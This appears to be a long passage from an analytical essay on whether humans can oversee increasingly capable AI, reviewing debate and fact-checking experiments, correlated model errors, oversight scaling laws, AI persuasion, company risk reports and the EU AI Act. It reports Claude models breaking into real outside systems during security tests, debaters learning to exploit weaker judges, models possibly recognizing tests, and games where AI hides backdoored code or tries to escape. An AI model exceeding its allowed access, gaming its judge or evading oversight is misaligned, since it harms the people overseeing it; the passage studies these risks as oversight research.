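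In both studies the debaters could read the story and the judges could not, but the judges could trust quotations that the software had verified, which probably helped a lot. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks such as mathematics and coding. Debate beat consultancy on every task. But on tasks where the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

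Two later studies chose human judges partly for their existing beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues tested 507 non-specialists on claims about little-known technologies, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic.

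| Human judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: stories, human debaters | not reported | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues: stories | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues: COVID-19 claims | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues: little-known technologies | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Rahman and colleagues found that when a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49% of judges who began with the right answer were still right at the end. The advantage of debate was clearest among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was about 5 points and could be due to chance.

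In the newest experiment, by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of judges in the debate group improved significantly, from 41% to 58%. The percentages imply a group of about 92 people. With a group that small, 58% is not clearly better than tossing a coin, and the gap between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges raised accuracy to 65%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

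AI models less capable than the debaters scored about 85% or more on the same claims before seeing any debate. Someone who asked one of those models would probably have done much better than someone who judged a debate. Khan and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap. An AI that could read the story was right about 92% of the time, compared with 88% for people judging a debate.

However, debate is mainly meant for AI that might be lying, and simply accepting its answers is then a much worse option. A judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. These studies suggest that debate gives people some protection against a dishonest AI, at least when they can verify part of the evidence. They don't show that debate helps people improve on an honest AI that sometimes makes mistakes.

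In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that the experiments used to test debate don't carry over to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how much better an AI scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. This difference matters in training because the judge's decisions become the AI's rewards. Carro and colleagues cite research in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters better at mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge's mistakes.

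### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues tested their proposal to ask people only about the cases where the AI is unsure. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key.

The AI fact-checker, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict. This confidence was a fairly good guide to how often the AI was right.

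The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, without selection for fact-checking skill, were individually right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored only 60.5% and the human majority 71.3%. When the human majority decided those 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. In a later round, people also saw the evidence the AI had found. Their majority vote was then right on 84.5% of the 280, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

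The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain from that later round is

14.6% × (84.5 − 60.5) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

That matches the reported rise from 87.7% to 91.3%, apart from rounding.

The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 uncertain sentences. People did not check the other 125 or so, because the AI was more confident about those sentences. Even perfect reviewers would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the method might do slightly worse on new ones.

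Combining people and AI in this way produced better judgments than either alone, but the gain depended on choosing which cases people saw. When people judged every sentence with the AI's help, they did better than unaided people but worse than the AI alone.

### Showing the evidence but not the verdict

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help, each with a separate group of people. Some groups saw only the search results or the selected evidence. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict or confidence, in various combinations. These are the results for three of the groups on the 280 uncertain sentences:

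| What people saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (implied by the other figures) | 69.8% |

Showing people only the evidence helped them when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the AI was right, but led to over-reliance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also led to over-reliance, but the harm from showing a verdict alone was not statistically clear. Evidence alone was probably safer because people still had to reach their own conclusion, and the quotations could be useful even when the AI had misread them.

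A debate with one AI argument for each verdict did not cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. People may have ignored it because it was so long. A bonus for accuracy did not stop people from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

At the rates in the table, people would do better seeing the AI's verdicts along with the evidence if the AI were right more than about 74% of the time. But on sentences that easy for the AI, its own answers would probably be more accurate than theirs. Showing only the evidence has the greatest advantage on the sentences the AI most often gets wrong.

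The statistical support for this finding is only moderate. Evidence was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly beat no help (*p* = 0.023). If none of them had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still produce a *p*-value that low about 19% of the time.

### What changed with practice

The evidence doesn't account for all of the jump to 84.5%, because that figure combined several people's votes and came from a round open to people who had taken part before. Individuals in that round were right on about 75% of the uncertain sentences. In a third wave of experiments, practised people scored 74% on the same sentences without help.

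On the full set of sentences, people's unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third. By then, seeing the AI's evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, which included reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered third-wave accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74% to 70%.

Asking people about the uncertain cases still worked. With practised people, the combination reached 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with evidence. The study is therefore good evidence for dividing the work by the AI's confidence, but weaker evidence that AI improves skilled people's judgment. The help mattered most to people still learning the task, as expected under the levelling view.

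Professional fact-checkers might have used the evidence better, or not needed it. Checking a single sentence is also much easier than checking a long report, where the errors may lie in how the facts fit together. The answer key came from people, so if the AI was right about a sentence and the fact-checkers were wrong, the study counted that as an AI error. Jain and colleagues expect this problem to grow because experts who can provide a reliable key will become harder to find.

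### When the judges are experts

None of the debate studies above tested human specialists judging claims in their own field, but other experiments come closer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists graded human and AI reviewers' criticisms of papers the scientists were qualified to assess, spending about three hours on each paper. Their grades show how good experts think the AI's criticisms are, but not whether reading those criticisms helps experts judge a paper better.

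*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) tested experts who used an AI to mark arousals (brief disturbances in sleep) in patients' recordings. The experts with AI typically didn't beat the AI alone at identifying individual arousals. But when they used it to check finished work and could see the basis for its output, they often beat it on the total counts that matter clinically. Experts differed widely in how much of the AI's advice they adopted, and some accepted its false alarms.

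Expertise may prevent only some of the errors people make when checking AI output. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways in which a check can fail. A person can carry it out incorrectly, or carry it out correctly and still accept a false claim. A lawyer who looks up a cited case is less likely than a lay person to misread it. But if the AI has left out a later case that overturned it, looking up the citation won't reveal the mistake.

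There is little experience from real use to fill the gap. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

The most convincing result would come from specialists who had practised with the AI and then judged its work in their own field. Their judgments should be checked against later experiments or events, not against the opinions of an expert panel. The specialists with AI help would have to outperform both the AI alone and specialists without it. If the AI was right 90% of the time and the specialists with its help 93%, detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 1,350 answers in each group.

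The specialists would also have to catch errors that the AI made with high confidence. The researchers should repeat the test with a model trained to mislead, and separately score how often the specialists catch its deceptions. If practised specialists with good tools did no better than they would by accepting the AI's answers, and couldn't reliably catch the misleading model's deceptions, that would be strong evidence against relying on this kind of oversight.

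## Whether human oversight keeps up as AI gets stronger

The experiments on oversight tested people against AI of a fixed ability, but AI keeps improving. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post critical of the field's preparations, describes the widely acknowledged problem that people won't be able to rate a superhuman model's work reliably. According to the post, the companies' best plan is to use ever smarter AI to help people supervise models.

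Optimists have good reasons to think human oversight could keep up as AI gets stronger. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so supervisors can be weaker than the AI they supervise. When work is too big to check all at once, people can break it into smaller parts. And the AI assistants that help people check should improve along with the systems being checked.

### When checking is as hard as producing

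Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 40,723 takes a long time by hand, but checking that 193 × 211 gives that number takes a minute. Formal proof checking in mathematics relies on the same difference.

*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) similarly proposes that software teams automate every check they can and have people make the rare, important decisions instead of reviewing every change. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but someone or something has to recognize which changes need a person's decision. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, more than half of the AI's errors were in sentences it was confident about, so those sentences were never sent to people.

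It is much harder to check that something is absent, such as a hidden tendency to misbehave. *Is alignment even falsifiable*, another forum post, points out that one bad act proves a model is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend), but that 1,000 clean tests don't prove the opposite. With 95% confidence, testers who see no failures can rule out only failure rates above roughly

3 / number of tests.

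A model that passes 1,000 tests could still misbehave in 0.3% of cases, or 3,000 times a day if it handles a million tasks. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Even then, the model might behave differently when it isn't being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

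Good tests are also hard to make. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The evaluators could still find faults in the model's judgment, though. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended research task. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

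### When the parts don't add up

Suppose an AI produces an argument with 100 steps, and after review each step has a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that every step is right is only 37%. At 99.9% per step, it rises to 90%. As AI takes on longer projects, reviewers have to check each part to a higher standard to keep the whole equally reliable.

Some errors come from how parts fit together. If one part of a program records distances in miles and another reads them as kilometres, two people who each review one part may both find nothing wrong. Reviewers can look for such mismatches where parts connect, but only if they know about the connection.

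Reviewers also have to decide whether the list of parts is complete. In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic divides its case about misalignment into eight claims. Most are about particular dangers, such as models that conceal strong abilities. The seventh is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning it hasn't overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. A reviewer could confirm the other seven claims and still not know whether this one is true.

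### When the assistant shares the AI's mistakes

An AI assistant can help only with errors it doesn't make itself. Take two models that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, the second would get nine of the first one's ten errors right. A simple measure of how far their errors overlap is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where the models agree if both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of questions. If they agree on 94%, their similarity is 0.67, and the second model gets only three of the first one's ten errors right.

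Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to account for which wrong answers models give and how confident they are. They applied it to 130 language models answering multiple-choice questions, and compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Using an assistant from another company may therefore help less than we hope.

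AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. One of the nine judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Across all nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after accuracy was adjusted for.

These models are old, and Goel and colleagues did not test whether assistants help human judges. They point out that AI oversight has shown promise on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In a more encouraging experiment, they trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already learned the task, and the larger models improved more when they were less similar to the smaller ones.

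This is a reason to keep people involved after AI becomes more accurate than they are. Someone who is right 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the AI's, would be right in seven of the ten cases the AI gets wrong, compared with three for the assistant in the example, which is more accurate but similar to the AI. But the person still has to work out when they are right and the AI is wrong.

### Modelling the gap between overseer and AI

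Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the AI. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, who tries to prevent bad behaviour, and a Houdini, who tries to get away with it. Each has a rating, and the standard formula for chess ratings converts the difference in ratings into the Guard's chance of winning.

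The researchers had AI models play both roles in four games and compared each model's ratings with its general ability, measured by a public ranking based on users' votes. In their theory, a player needs some minimum ability to play at all, and beyond some higher level more ability makes no difference. Between those levels, its rating rises in a straight line with ability. If the Guard's line is steeper than the Houdini's, oversight becomes easier as both improve by the same amount. The Guard's line was steeper in every game except one, which involved harmful code hidden in a program, where the Houdini's was steeper.

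People could also bridge a large gap in stages. A trusted model would oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Adding stages makes each one easier, but all of them have to succeed. Suppose the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in either role, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able AI trying to evade it. Overseeing the final AI directly would work 50% of the time, compared with 58% for two stages, 56% for three and 52% for four.

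Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success in each game for a 400-point gap, using the best number of stages:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful code hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

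A 400-point gap is large enough that, on the public ranking, users would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of 11. The debate result is also worse than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

I would not treat these figures as forecasts.

 

No people took part, and the researchers told the models to deceive instead of studying models that had learned to. They also assumed that the straight lines continue for stronger models and that the stages are independent of each other. The 10% for Backdoor Code probably depends heavily on the lines continuing, because even the strongest Houdinis won only about half of their actual games against the weakest Guards.

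The theory is more useful for showing what it would mean for oversight to keep up. AI assistance would have to raise supervisors' ability at least as fast as the AI's ability to evade them grows. Even a low failure rate may not be enough if companies have to repeat the process for each new model. A process that fails 1% of the time has a 50% chance of failing at least once in 69 repetitions.

### Why a persuasive assistant can mislead a judge

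Supervisors also have to resist arguments that are convincing but wrong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy issues by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points more. AI also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers. None of the 275 people who argued about policy in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as AI's.

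AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05).

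An argument should change a judge's mind only if it is more likely to appear when the conclusion is true:

odds after = odds before × (chance of hearing the argument if the conclusion is true / chance of hearing it if it is false).

If an AI can argue equally well for either side, a good argument is as likely for a false conclusion as for a true one, so a judge who starts at 50% should stay there. A judge who thinks such an argument is three times as likely for a true conclusion as for a false one will move to 75%, becoming more confident but no more accurate.

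These listeners were not professionals checking work in their own field. AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0). The persuasive effects also faded, with AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that would be little help to a supervisor who has to approve something the same day.

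Experts may be able to learn from a stronger AI. Forty-three of the debaters spent about eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said in their past conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims, but became only 1 point more persuasive, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). Professional Go players seem to have learned much more from AI, but they had years to do it.

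### How AI companies and outsiders check the work

*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Some worried about losing the technical skills they needed to supervise Claude, which the company called a "paradox of supervision". More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. These are self-reports, not measurements of skill, but they come from experts who use AI heavily and understand how it fails.

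A later investigation by Anthropic shows why the company can't rely on people alone. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had left them connected to the internet. The company first looked for such cases with an AI-run search, which missed some of the relevant records. Staff found those records, which contained the fourth incident, while preparing files for METR.

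Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person would need more than 80 working years to read those at one minute each. The second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all the known cases is reassuring, but if Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of misbehaviour in its own records, this search could have missed it too.

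METR's reviews show how well outside experts can judge the claims of a company that knows far more than they do. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

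The reviewers could find weaknesses in Anthropic's argument, but their agreement depended on something that will stop being true as models improve. They also relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing.

In November, after getting much more private data, METR published a review of another section, on the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report from February, had concluded that the company didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk.

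Better access helps, but reviewers also need a reliable way to measure the risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

### Where future overseers will come from

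Today's expert supervisors mostly learned their professions before AI could do much of the work, but their successors may have fewer chances to learn. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used US payroll records to compare jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the more exposed jobs and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% a year earlier, and there is no similar gap among experienced workers.

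The gap seems to come mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. It is concentrated in jobs where AI tends to do tasks itself and in jobs that rely on knowledge people can learn from books. Employment has risen among experienced workers in jobs that rely more on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and mentoring. If employers hire fewer beginners, they may eventually run short of experienced workers as well.

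Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. Fewer junior jobs wouldn't necessarily mean fewer excellent supervisors, because employers might still hire the most promising candidates and train them better. But it would be risky to count on this, because a company that trains a junior pays the full cost, and a competitor can later hire that person.

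*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a similar problem for knowledge in general. In its mathematical model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to make the effort. Each person may decide better today, but the shared knowledge needed for future decisions shrinks. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort enough, that knowledge eventually disappears. Better ways of pooling what people learn make this less likely.

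This is a theory, and now that AI proves major theorems, it's unclear how much new knowledge will have to come from people. But for oversight, the supervisors' own understanding matters. A library of correct AI-written explanations won't help them much if they haven't learned enough to notice a wrong one.

### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to overrule or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training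 and authority.

Companies can easily give overseers a stop button and the authority to press it, but knowing when to press it is harder. Knowing about automation bias doesn't seem to be enough. Errors planted in ChatGPT's output misled the doctors in Pakistan even though they had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. People can probably notice obvious malfunctions, especially with good warnings, but the evidence gives much less reason to expect them to catch rare, subtle errors by a system that is usually better than they are. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch, so a company could meet many of the Act's requirements on paper without knowing whether its overseers catch any.

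The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their errors are independent, 4% get through. If both people tend to make mistakes on the same faces, so that the second catches half of the false matches the first misses, 10% get through.

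Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone that date to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. By then, the systems people oversee will probably be much stronger than those in nearly all the experiments that tested whether people can oversee AI.
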